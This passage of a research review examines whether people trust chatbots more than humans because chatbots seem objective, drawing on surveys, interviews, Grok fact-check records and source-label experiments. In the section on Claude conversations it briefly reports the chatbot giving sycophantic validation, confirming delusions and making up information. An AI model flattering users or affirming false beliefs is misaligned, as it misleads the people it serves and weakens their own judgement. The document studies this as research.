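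For a share near 50%, the usual margin of error is about ±3 points with 1,075 people and about ±7 points with 189. Both margins are far too small to explain a 30-point gap between chatbots and politicians. A carefully run survey can also have a low index score. The World Values Survey uses random sampling but averages 0.195 because it covers fewer countries, although its much larger samples are still equivalent to about 5,700 people.

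The more serious problem, as Hadfield notes, is that even a sample with the right mix of ages and countries can mislead if the people within each group are unusual. Weighting cannot fix this. Everyone in Global Dialogues is online and has signed up for paid studies, and about half use AI daily by choice. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 34% of respondents used a standalone system such as ChatGPT every week. The two surveys' questions differ, but the results suggest that Global Dialogues participants use AI more than most people do.

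### Whether people think AI is less biased than people

People can trust a chatbot to act in their interests without thinking it neutral. The polling company Ipsos uses a closer measure of perceived objectivity, asking people whether they agree that they trust AI "not to discriminate or show bias toward any group", and whether they agree with the same statement about people. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that an average of 54% across 30 countries trusted AI in this respect, and 45% trusted people.

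The gap also existed in 2024, with the same averages, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which collects earlier waves. In 2023, 56% trusted AI not to discriminate. The set of countries has changed over the years, so a difference of two points means little, and the trend is best described as flat. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), from the company's June 2026 survey of 32 countries, reports that the arrival of ChatGPT shifted attitudes to AI in general between 2022 and 2023, and that they have changed little since.

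The result also holds in most of the countries surveyed. Ipsos (2024) reported that in 29 of 32, more people thought humans were likelier to discriminate than AI. If Ipsos derived this from the two separate statements, it has the same weakness as the 58% figure, because respondents may not have compared AI with people directly. If on average 54% trust AI to be unbiased and 45% trust people to be, the share who trust AI but not people could be anywhere between 9% and 54%.

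This is the best survey evidence for the claim that chatbots seem objective, though it supports only a modest version of it. On average, more people expect impartiality from AI than from people. But almost half of respondents did not say they trust AI to be unbiased, which would be surprising if most people assumed that machines are neutral.

The statements also cover only part of perceived objectivity, because they are about discrimination between groups. A chatbot could treat every ethnic group alike and still recommend its maker's products or favour one party's economic policy. Respondents may have had hiring software or face recognition in mind rather than a chatbot. The comparison also favours AI, because "people" means everyone, including bigots and strangers. Someone can think that people in general discriminate without thinking that their own doctor does.

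People can believe that AI is fair and still feel uncomfortable with it. In the same 2025 wave, 53% of respondents told Ipsos that products and services using AI made them nervous. That share and the share who trusted AI not to discriminate add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have held both views.

### Polls that find distrust

American polls about the accuracy of AI have had much less favourable results. In a 2024 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and USAFacts, about two-thirds of US adults were not very confident, or not at all confident, that chatbots and AI search results provide reliable and factual information (Fortune, 2024).

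Americans are using AI more without trusting it more. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a 2026 Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected US adults. Only 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most of the time or almost always, while 76% chose "sometimes" or "hardly ever". These shares had barely changed since April 2025, although the share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%. The headline's claim of falling trust better fits people's views of AI's effects, since 55% said it does more harm than good in daily life, up from 44%.

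In the same poll, 5% of Americans thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI's development, and 47% thought they were not. The question was about the organisations' agendas rather than the chatbots, so the result does not show that users think chatbots' answers are biased.

Participants in a Singapore study trusted AI fact-checkers less than human institutions. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) tested a chatbot that checks claims in messaging apps, then measured how much participants trusted information from three kinds of fact-checker. On a 7-point scale, the Singapore government averaged 5.45, Singapore news outlets 5.01 and AI systems 4.51. The gap between the government and AI was about 0.74 standard deviations (d = 0.74), larger than most effects in research on algorithm aversion. AI still scored above the middle of the scale, so participants trusted it somewhat.

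| Survey | What respondents judged | Result for AI | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, three rounds | Whether chatbots act in their best interests | 50% trust | Not in the pooled result |
| Tech and Social Cohesion, one round | Whether each acts in their best interests | 58% trust | 28% trust elected officials |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Whether each avoids discrimination and bias | 54% trust | 45% trust people |
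| Fortune, AP-NORC poll | Whether chatbots and AI search give factual information | About two-thirds not confident | Not asked in this question |
| The Decoder, Quinnipiac poll | How often AI-generated information can be trusted | 21% at least most of the time | Not asked in this question |
| *Fact Checking Chatbot* | Information from each fact-checker | 4.51 out of 7 | Government 5.45, news outlets 5.01 |

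### Why the polls disagree

Much of the disagreement between these surveys arises because the Collective Intelligence Project asked about goodwill, Ipsos about impartiality, and Quinnipiac about accuracy. A woman who thinks that her chatbot tries to help her but often gets dates and doses wrong could, without contradicting herself, tell the Collective Intelligence Project that she trusts it to act in her best interests, tell Ipsos that she trusts AI not to discriminate, and tell Quinnipiac that she trusts AI-generated information "sometimes". She would count as trusting in the first two surveys and as distrustful in the third.

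The answer options also affect how much trust a survey finds. Someone who relies on AI for recipes but not for medical advice can sensibly answer "sometimes", which Quinnipiac's results group with "hardly ever". The same person might well choose trust if the only options were trust and distrust.

Respondents may also picture different things depending on the wording. "AI" can bring to mind fake videos, job losses or a company's automated phone line, whereas "your chatbot" brings to mind a program the respondent has chosen. The Reuters Institute found that trust is concentrated among a few major brands, with ChatGPT ahead, so a question about AI in general probably produces lower trust than one about a favourite product. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) instead asks how much people trust individual AI brands to do the right thing, and a reply could express a view of the company,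 the product or both.

These problems grow when a survey covers many countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that awareness and use of AI vary so much between countries that a question clear in one may confuse people in another. A difference between two countries' results can therefore reflect what people understand by "AI" as well as how much they trust it.

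Whether a survey finds that people trust chatbots more than humans can depend on which humans it asks about. The Pew Research Center's *Views of elected officials* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries about five characteristics of their elected officials, and the ratings were generally fairly negative, so chatbots can outrank politicians easily. Governments as a whole do not do much better, since the OECD's *Trust in government* puts trust in national governments at about 40% across its member countries. But trust in government varies widely. According to Stanford HAI, 81% of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Even if people in both countries trusted chatbots equally, chatbots could rank above the government in the United States and below it in Singapore.

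Quinnipiac and AP-NORC asked about AI without comparing it to humans, so their results cannot refute the claim that people trust chatbots more than humans. Someone who trusts AI "sometimes" may trust members of Congress "hardly ever". Similarly, many people could still distrust both AI and politicians, despite the Collective Intelligence Project's ranking.

Finally, a survey will usually find more trust if many of its respondents use AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people who know more about AI also tend to use it and trust it more. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of regular users trust chatbots and 20% of other people do. If half the population are regular users, 45% of people trust chatbots, but a survey in which 90% of respondents are regular users would find that a majority, 65%, do.

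Sampling cannot explain the whole difference between the surveys, though. In the Quinnipiac poll, 27% of respondents had never used AI. Even if none of them trusted it, the 21% who did would make up only about 29% of those who had used it, far below the 50% to 58% in Global Dialogues. Differences between countries may explain some of the rest. In a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG that Stanford HAI summarises, 53% of employees worldwide trusted AI at work, compared with 40% to 48% in most of North America and Europe. That gap is too small to account for the remaining difference, so the wording of the questions probably matters a great deal.

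### Why a ranking does not reveal a cause

The Global Dialogues ranking at first seems like good evidence for the "no agenda" explanation, which predicts that chatbots do best against sources with an obvious agenda. Politicians and corporations have obvious agendas and rank below chatbots. Public research institutions, which are supposed to be impartial, rank above chatbots.

Civil servants fit the objectivity explanation less well. In many countries they have a duty to be neutral and gain nothing personally from most of their decisions, yet participants trusted them less than chatbots. Some participants may think civil servants are corrupt or serve the government of the day. Others may have had slow or rude service. It is also unclear whether family doctors fit the explanation, because patients value their training and personal loyalty at least as much as their impartiality.

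Perceived competence explains the ranking about as well as perceived objectivity does. Doctors and researchers have expert knowledge, whereas many people doubt that politicians know much about the subjects they discuss. Helpfulness could also explain the ranking, since a chatbot answers at once and a ministry may not answer at all. Sources that seem objective often seem knowledgeable too, so a trust ranking cannot separate the effect of objectivity from that of competence.

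Ipsos measured beliefs about bias and the Collective Intelligence Project measured trust, but they surveyed different people about different things, so their averages cannot show whether the people who think AI is unbiased are the ones who trust their chatbot. Even if they are, enthusiasm for AI could cause both opinions. A more informative survey would have each person rate chatbots and several kinds of human for neutrality, competence and goodwill as well as trust. Asking people why they trust a source would help only a little, because they may not know, although interviews can show which reasons come to mind.

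## Interviews with users and records of real use

Interviewers can ask people why they trust a chatbot and watch them use it. Records of use show what people do when they face a real dispute, illness or relationship problem, but the records seldom include their reasons.

### How regular users explain their trust

In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, a research organisation, interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India. All of them used a chatbot at least once a week and followed the news at least somewhat closely. Each person spent an hour on a video call, sharing their screen while they questioned a chatbot and talked through what they were doing (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, *Action, Ease & Personalization*, 2026).

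Interviewees generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media, apart from the outlets they used themselves. Some saw chatbots as less biased than other sources, while others worried that chatbots were biased too. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues don't say how many held each view, because 53 people chosen for their variety cannot show how common a view is. The Media Research Center, an American campaign group, nonetheless reported that a majority of AI users in the two countries believe chatbots are unbiased, a claim the interviews do not support.

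One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot give biased information, which is very close to the "no agenda" explanation. A more common reason for thinking chatbots unbiased seems to have been that they combine many sources. Several Americans mentioned that chatbots draw on news outlets with different points of view. Many of the Indians saw them as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library". Another used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and links to what it finds, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. The earlier *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024), a study of young people in Bangalore and New York, lists among their rules of thumb that generative AI can answer doubts because it "aggregates perspectives".

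People who hold the aggregator view think the sources may all be biased, but that their biases cancel out. The machine heuristic is instead the belief that the machine itself has no motives. People who hold the aggregator view should lose trust if they learn that every link comes from one side, but people who think machines have no opinions might not.

The aggregator view also depends on how much weight each source gets. Only one interviewee, an American, wondered about this, and suggested that a chatbot relying 70% on Fox News and the rest on CNN should move closer to an even split. But equal weighting cannot remove a bias that most sources share. Many Indian interviewees said they used chatbots to escape the bias of mainstream media, but Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that the underlying models were trained largely on those same media.

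An American who relied heavily on Google's Gemini for headlines called the results "pretty unbiased, unlike certain news channels", but wished for an app that gave both sides and was "so unbiased that I knew I could trust it". This user saw apparent objectivity as a reason for trust but did not fully trust Gemini. These remarks give some support to the claim that people trust chatbots because chatbots seem objective, though they are evidence only of the user's stated reasons.

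Interviewees also liked chatbots for many reasons unrelated to neutrality. They liked the speed, the short bullet points, the absence of advertisements and being able to ask for a simpler or more detailed explanation. Many enjoyed the upbeat tone, and several liked being told they had asked a great question. An American who used Microsoft's Copilot to navigate a confusing website was glad not to have to admit the difficulty to a human. An Indian interviewee called the chatbot a "brother" or "guru" because it never tired of irritating questions.

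### Journalists, links and second chances

Few interviewees knew much about how chatbots or journalists work. They often described news outlets as credible, but when asked how they could tell, almost nobody offered more than a vague sense that some outlets lean to one side. Many said that chatbots "read" or "understand" things. Most assumed that an answer accurately reflected the pages it linked to, and most treated the links themselves as proof of accuracy. One American saw no need to open them because "you can always double check if you want to".

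Interviewees had familiar complaints about the news media, such as political slant, commercial interests and sensationalism, rather than a preference for one method of establishing facts over another. Most had no equally familiar complaint about chatbots, but at least one called them a "black box" and worried that they might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. If such suspicions spread, chatbots could lose some of their advantage over the media even if they stayed just as accurate.

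The comparison also depended on the kind of journalism. One Indian interviewee, who avoided Indian television news because of its bias, trusted written reports from the scene most, then chatbots, and YouTube videos least. Another, who worked in law, trusted chatbots to give a more balanced view than a single journalist but had caught them inventing facts about court cases.

Well over half of the interviewees said that a chatbot had given them wrong information at least once, and none had stopped using chatbots because of it. But in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people quickly lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that conversation allows for second chances, since a user can tell a chatbot to correct itself but can't do that with a newspaper article. Another likely reason is that the interviewers recruited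 only weekly users, which excluded people who had given up on chatbots after a bad answer. About half of US adults never use a chatbot, according to the Pew Research Center.

Interviewees mostly checked answers when the stakes were high or when an answer contradicted what they already believed. One person in India, for example, compared ChatGPT's answers about gold prices with their own thinking. This habit could make a chatbot seem more objective than it is. People who check only the answers they disagree with will find errors mainly in those, so a chatbot whose answers match their opinions will appear reliable.

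Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their team knows and values journalism, and that this may have affected the interviews. The direction of any effect is hard to guess, since interviewees criticised the news media freely.

### Authority before ChatGPT

People in India associated AI with neutrality before ChatGPT was released. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), based on interviews, reports that people associated AI with being "neutral" and "human-free", and that this gave its decisions authority. Many respondents described government AI projects as a way to modernise an inefficient system for delivering resources. Kapania and colleagues studied the authority Indian users give to AI in *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (2022). They found that users often treated AI judgments as correct and safe whatever the stakes, according to the summary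 in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

These users cannot have been responding to the fluent, friendly answers of today's chatbots, so AI's reputation alone seems able to produce much trust. But people in India associated AI with more than neutrality. In a 2019 international survey cited in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness*, Indians ranked first in rating AI as exciting, futuristic and mostly good for society. Hope for progress could lead people to accept a system's decisions even if they had never considered whether it was impartial. Kapania's phrase "right and safe" suggests that users may also have been thinking of accuracy.

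### Asking a bot whether a post is true

On the social network X, users can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. Grok answers publicly, usually within seconds. For a time, users could also ask Perplexity this way. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most were about politics, economics and current events, where a neutral judge would be most useful.

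People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both bots answered on X, so the overall politics of its users cannot explain the difference. Both Republicans and Democrats requested checks on Republicans' posts more often than on Democrats' posts. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had done in earlier research.

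Grok and Perplexity disagree too often to be treated as interchangeable neutral judges. On posts that both had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a smaller gap from a later version of the paper, in which one Grok model agreed with fact-checkers 57.9% of the time on 188 posts and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The low agreement among humans shows that many of the posts were hard to judge, so a bot that disagrees with them is not necessarily biased.

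Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans to find out whether partisans respond differently to Grok and Perplexity. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' responses differed by party when they knew that a check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

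This is a problem for any explanation that treats "AI" as one neutral kind of source. A chatbot's brand can acquire a political identity, as a newspaper's can, and people may then trust it because it seems to be on their side. But a chatbot can have a partisan following without partisans rejecting its answers. Perplexity's users on X leaned Democratic, yet its name did not divide participants in the experiment.

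The number of requests to Grok is imperfect evidence of trust, because some users tag it to mock the author of a post rather than to learn anything. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify a sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, and it labeled 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Other users may tag Grok because they expect its reply to win them a public argument.

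Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. The interviewees who treated links as proof of accuracy would have found none in most of these answers. Users kept asking anyway, which suggests that they either trusted Grok without sources or were satisfied with a quick opinion.

X also has a human alternative, Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how much people would have used Community Notes if Grok had never been introduced. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. Some users seem to have replaced human fact-checkers with a chatbot.

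Users who asked Grok about a post did not necessarily do so because it seemed more objective than people, since many had no human-written note to consult instead. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about carried a visible Community Note. Volunteers can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent these from being shown beneath it. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true, so Community Notes could not have displayed the answer for about half of them.

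### Handing over judgement to Claude

A wrong answer does little harm when someone is checking a stranger's post, but users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude sometimes ask it to decide whether they should leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used language models to screen and classify the conversations so that researchers could find patterns without reading private messages.

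Anthropic looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The Decoder reports Anthropic's rates for the severe forms.

| Severe potential for | What it looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
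| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low partly because many conversations are about topics like software, which made up about 40% of use. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those on software development. Even at these low rates, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for distorted beliefs.

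In the conversations about values, users asked Claude to judge, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right". They may have thought it impartial, though it had heard only their side. When users treated Claude as an authority, they most often cast it as an expert, mentor or adviser, and some told it that it knew better than they did. This seems to reflect belief in its competence more than in its neutrality, but the study's classifiers did not measure beliefs about neutrality, so the evidence is inconclusive.

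Users seem to have liked these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, so users may have given some of those ratings because Claude agreed with them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have judged a different answer.

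Sharma and colleagues found few cases in which the harm had visibly occurred. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted in ways they regretted or that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by Claude and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. The classifiers also made mistakes, and the rates may differ for other chatbots, which attract different users and answer differently.

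### Advice that people say they followed

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues recruited 2,302 people, a sample representative of the UK, for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025). Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

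The participants had not sought out the chatbot, so the result depends less on enthusiasts than the interviews or the records from X and Claude do. They also followed its advice despite an instruction to treat it with caution. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear difference between low-stakes and high-stakes advice, and concluded that people did not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

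That does not mean they relied on it too much, because the advice in this experiment was mostly harmless. An automatic filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, and a manual review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages had needed replacing. Following the advice brought no special benefit, though. After two to three weeks, people who had discussed personal problems had no higher well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

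The 75.6% figure is self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. Some advice may also have been easy to follow or close to what they already planned to do. The high rate in the hobby group suggests that people readily report following a chatbot's suggestions even when nothing important is at stake.

Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of algorithm aversion, but they had no group that received advice from a human. Their experiment shows that people are willing to act on a chatbot's advice, but not whether they would have followed the same advice more or less often if it had come from a friend or a nurse.

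The content of the advice may have mattered more than who gave it. When the chatbot had access to participants' personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Participants were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, although the researchers did not deliberately vary how surprising it was. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a separate experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. If they had trusted the AI simply because it was a machine without an agenda, the quality of its reasons should have made less difference.

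## Experiments that change only the label on the source

Luettgau and colleagues did not include a group that was told GPT-4o's advice came from a person. Label experiments include that comparison. If people trust chatbots because machines seem to have no agenda, an AI label should make a source seem more neutral and its message more convincing.

### The same debate under two labels

Ballot and colleagues measured both in one experiment. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and some experience with chatbots. Participants described a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then debated it for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, which had instructions to talk them out of it. One group knew it was talking to an AI. The researchers told another group that it was talking to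 a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire department.

To make the human label believable, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. In both debating groups, a second copy of the model rewrote each reply to sound human, so that the wording would not differ between the labels.

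Average confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.06 points under the AI label and rose by 0.82 points in the control group. Confidence fell by 5.88 points more under the human label than under the AI label (95% CI 2.58 to 9.17; d = 0.30). Which of the three human roles participants had heard about made no difference. The share who went from believing the theory to doubting it was 18% under the human label and 12% under the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance.

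Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to see the AI as neutral. Earlier studies they cite had found that partisans rate news credited to AI as less biased. But participants rated the AI-labelled partner as less neutral than the supposed human (d = 0.52). The ratings covered, for example, whether the partner's position was rooted in objective analysis and whether bias influenced its reasoning. Participants also felt that the AI put more pressure on their freedom to decide and damaged their self-image more.

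### How much of the gap neutrality explains

Ballot and colleagues then calculated how much of the human label's advantage went through perceived neutrality. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the supposed human 0.68 points more neutral than the AI. Each extra point of perceived neutrality went with 5.65 points less confidence in the conspiracy theory after the debate. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that neutrality could explain:

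0.68 × 5.65 ≈ 3.8 points

The indirect effect is about two-thirds of the 5.88-point gap. This fraction is rough because the two figures come from separate statistical models and the confidence interval for the indirect effect is wide, from 2.14 to 5.91.

The calculation supports half of the "no agenda" explanation, because people changed their minds more when their partner seemed neutral. It contradicts the other half, because the human seemed neutral rather than the chatbot.

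Even the supportive half is only suggestive, because participants rated neutrality after the debate, and changing their minds could already have made the other side seem fair. The researchers could randomly assign only the labels, not how neutral the other side seemed, and people who readily see others as fair may also be easier to persuade.

Another problem is that the researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human. About 180 remained, so roughly a third of the group was excluded, and those who remained may have been the most trusting. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI-label group did, including them would cut the human label's advantage from 5.88 points to about 4. If they had not changed their minds at all, the advantage would be less than 2. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial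 belief, but the researchers did not measure how gullible they were.

The experiment also had no debate without a label, so it cannot show whether the AI label made the chatbot seem less neutral or whether a journalist in training seems unusually neutral.

Within the AI-label group, people who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the chatbot as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). The theory predicts this pattern among people who hold the stereotype, even if the average participant does not. However, participants also answered the questions about the heuristic after the debate, and one of the statements was "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs." Someone who enjoyed the conversation could agree with that without holding any general view of machines.

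*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) avoided the timing problem by changing perceived neutrality before the conversation. Its 2,144 American participants each held a common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

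Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Participants who read this warning wrote more and argued more.

This is good evidence that perceived bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. But nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained, so most of it did not depend on participants believing the chatbot was neutral. The warnings about the opposing party also reduced persuasion more than a general notice about bias, which added that AI companies try to correct it. People may therefore mind a chatbot that seems to be against them more than one that is just not perfectly neutral. Because all participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, the experiment can't show whether chatbots begin with an advantage over people.

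### Experiments in which the label made little difference

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used nearly the same procedure as Ballot and colleagues but found no significant effect of the label. Their 955 participants debated a belief with GPT-4o, which the researchers introduced as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. A more human-like writing style made no significant difference either.

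Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data. The data were about 518,000 times more likely under a model without the label or the writing style than under one that included them. The larger model contained several combinations of label, style and type of belief, and Bayes factors penalise unnecessary terms, so the evidence against an effect of the label alone is weaker than this number suggests.

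The contrast between the labels was also weaker than in the COVID-19 experiment, because participants could take an "expert" to be a computer program. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Written messages gave a similar result. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy that few people feel strongly about, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had produced the message, some that a policy expert had written it, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points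 on a 100-point scale. The AI label made them 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label, but the confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more.

This range is more informative than "no significant effect" because it is compatible with a modest penalty but very little benefit. It is therefore evidence against the idea that an AI label makes a message more persuasive. Among participants who believed the label, the penalty was 1.82 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Older people responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have been less persuasive.

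In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans discussed a false or unsupported belief with ChatGPT. The researchers told each participant that their partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey respondent who disagreed with them. ChatGPT reduced participants' certainty in the belief more when it was labeled an expert than when it was labeled a respondent, but labeling it ChatGPT had no significant advantage over labeling it a respondent. Participants' views of how objective AI is had no detectable effect on how much ChatGPT persuaded them, which conflicts with the correlation in the COVID-19 debates. Goel (2025), one of the researchers, suggests in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that the content of the messages may have mattered more than who seemed to deliver them.

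In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought an AI or a human had written it. Warning readers about AI beforehand reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

### Advice from a doctor, a nurse or a scientist

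Experiments that ask people to rate advice have been less favourable to AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people short exchanges about topics such as giving up smoking, with identical answers attributed to a physician, an AI chatbot or a physician working with AI. In the first of two experiments, participants rated the advice as less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathetic under the AI label than under the physician's, though no harder to understand. Ratings of reliability and empathy were also lower when the label named a physician working with AI.

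In the second experiment, participants were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had been involved. Reis and colleagues then offered them a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice, and 18.5% of those shown the AI label saved it, compared with 19.3% of those shown the physician label. Saving a link may show only curiosity, but the AI label evidently did not put people off trying the tool.

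The gap was similar for nurses. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 Americans read advice labeled as coming from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They rated the advice's credibility on a 5-point scale, giving the human nurse 3.53, the AI nurse 3.13 and ChatGPT 3.21. Advice that matched common sense was rated 3.46 and accurate advice that did not was rated 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI sources.

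Advice on freezing eggs did not seem less politically biased when it came from an AI, as Landrum and colleagues had expected it would. The typical participant saw no political bias in the advice whatever its source, so there was little room for an AI to look more neutral than a nurse. This may be common in everyday medicine, and if patients don't suspect the nurse of having an agenda, an AI's impartiality has no special appeal.

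The more sceptical participants were of conventional medicine, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, though this was not true of ChatGPT. Landrum explains in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) that the most sceptical participants saw the AI nurse and the human nurse as equally competent. This resembles the displaced distrust that Molina and Sundar described, but Landrum calls the finding exploratory and is trying to replicate it.

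German researchers measured perceived objectivity directly in February 2024. Their 1,059 participants read the same chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen, supposedly with either a chatbot or a scientist. The researchers expected the chatbot to seem more objective, but participants rated the scientist higher. They also rated the scientist as more trustworthy, at 5.64 out of 7 compared with 5.11 for the chatbot (d ≈ 0.5).

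In the researchers' statistical model, the link between the scientist label and perceived objectivity was 0.18, and the link between objectivity and trustworthiness was 0.85. These are standardised coefficients, which put differently measured variables on a common scale. Their product, 0.15, is about three-fifths of the label's total effect on trustworthiness (0.25), close to the fraction in the COVID-19 debates. But the 0.85 link is so strong that participants may hardly have distinguished the question about objectivity from the one about trustworthiness.

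### Headlines, translations and online comments

In August and September 2023, Altay and Gilardi (2024, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*) showed Americans news headlines written by journalists or by an early version of ChatGPT. An AI label reduced belief in the headlines and willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headlines were true or false and whether journalists or ChatGPT had written them. Labelling headlines as "false" had an effect more than three times as large.

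Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment to find out why. The AI label lowered ratings when they left it unexplained or said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they said that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. Readers therefore seem to have objected to the absence of people. According to the machine heuristic, that absence should have reassured them, because no person could have slanted the story.

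*Labeling AI-generated media online*, a later paper, found clearer effects for labels on social media posts, which reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. But the posts had AI-generated images, so the labels, unlike labels on written advice, also suggested that the pictured event may never have happened.

AI labels also lowered ratings of writing outside news and medicine. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* rated the same advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than from another online worker. In *Human or machine?*, translations labelled as AI work scored 12.35 out of 15 for quality, and those labelled as human work scored 13.67. The label also affected what participants did, as they made an average of 7.48 corrections to the supposed AI translations and 6.35 to the supposed human ones.

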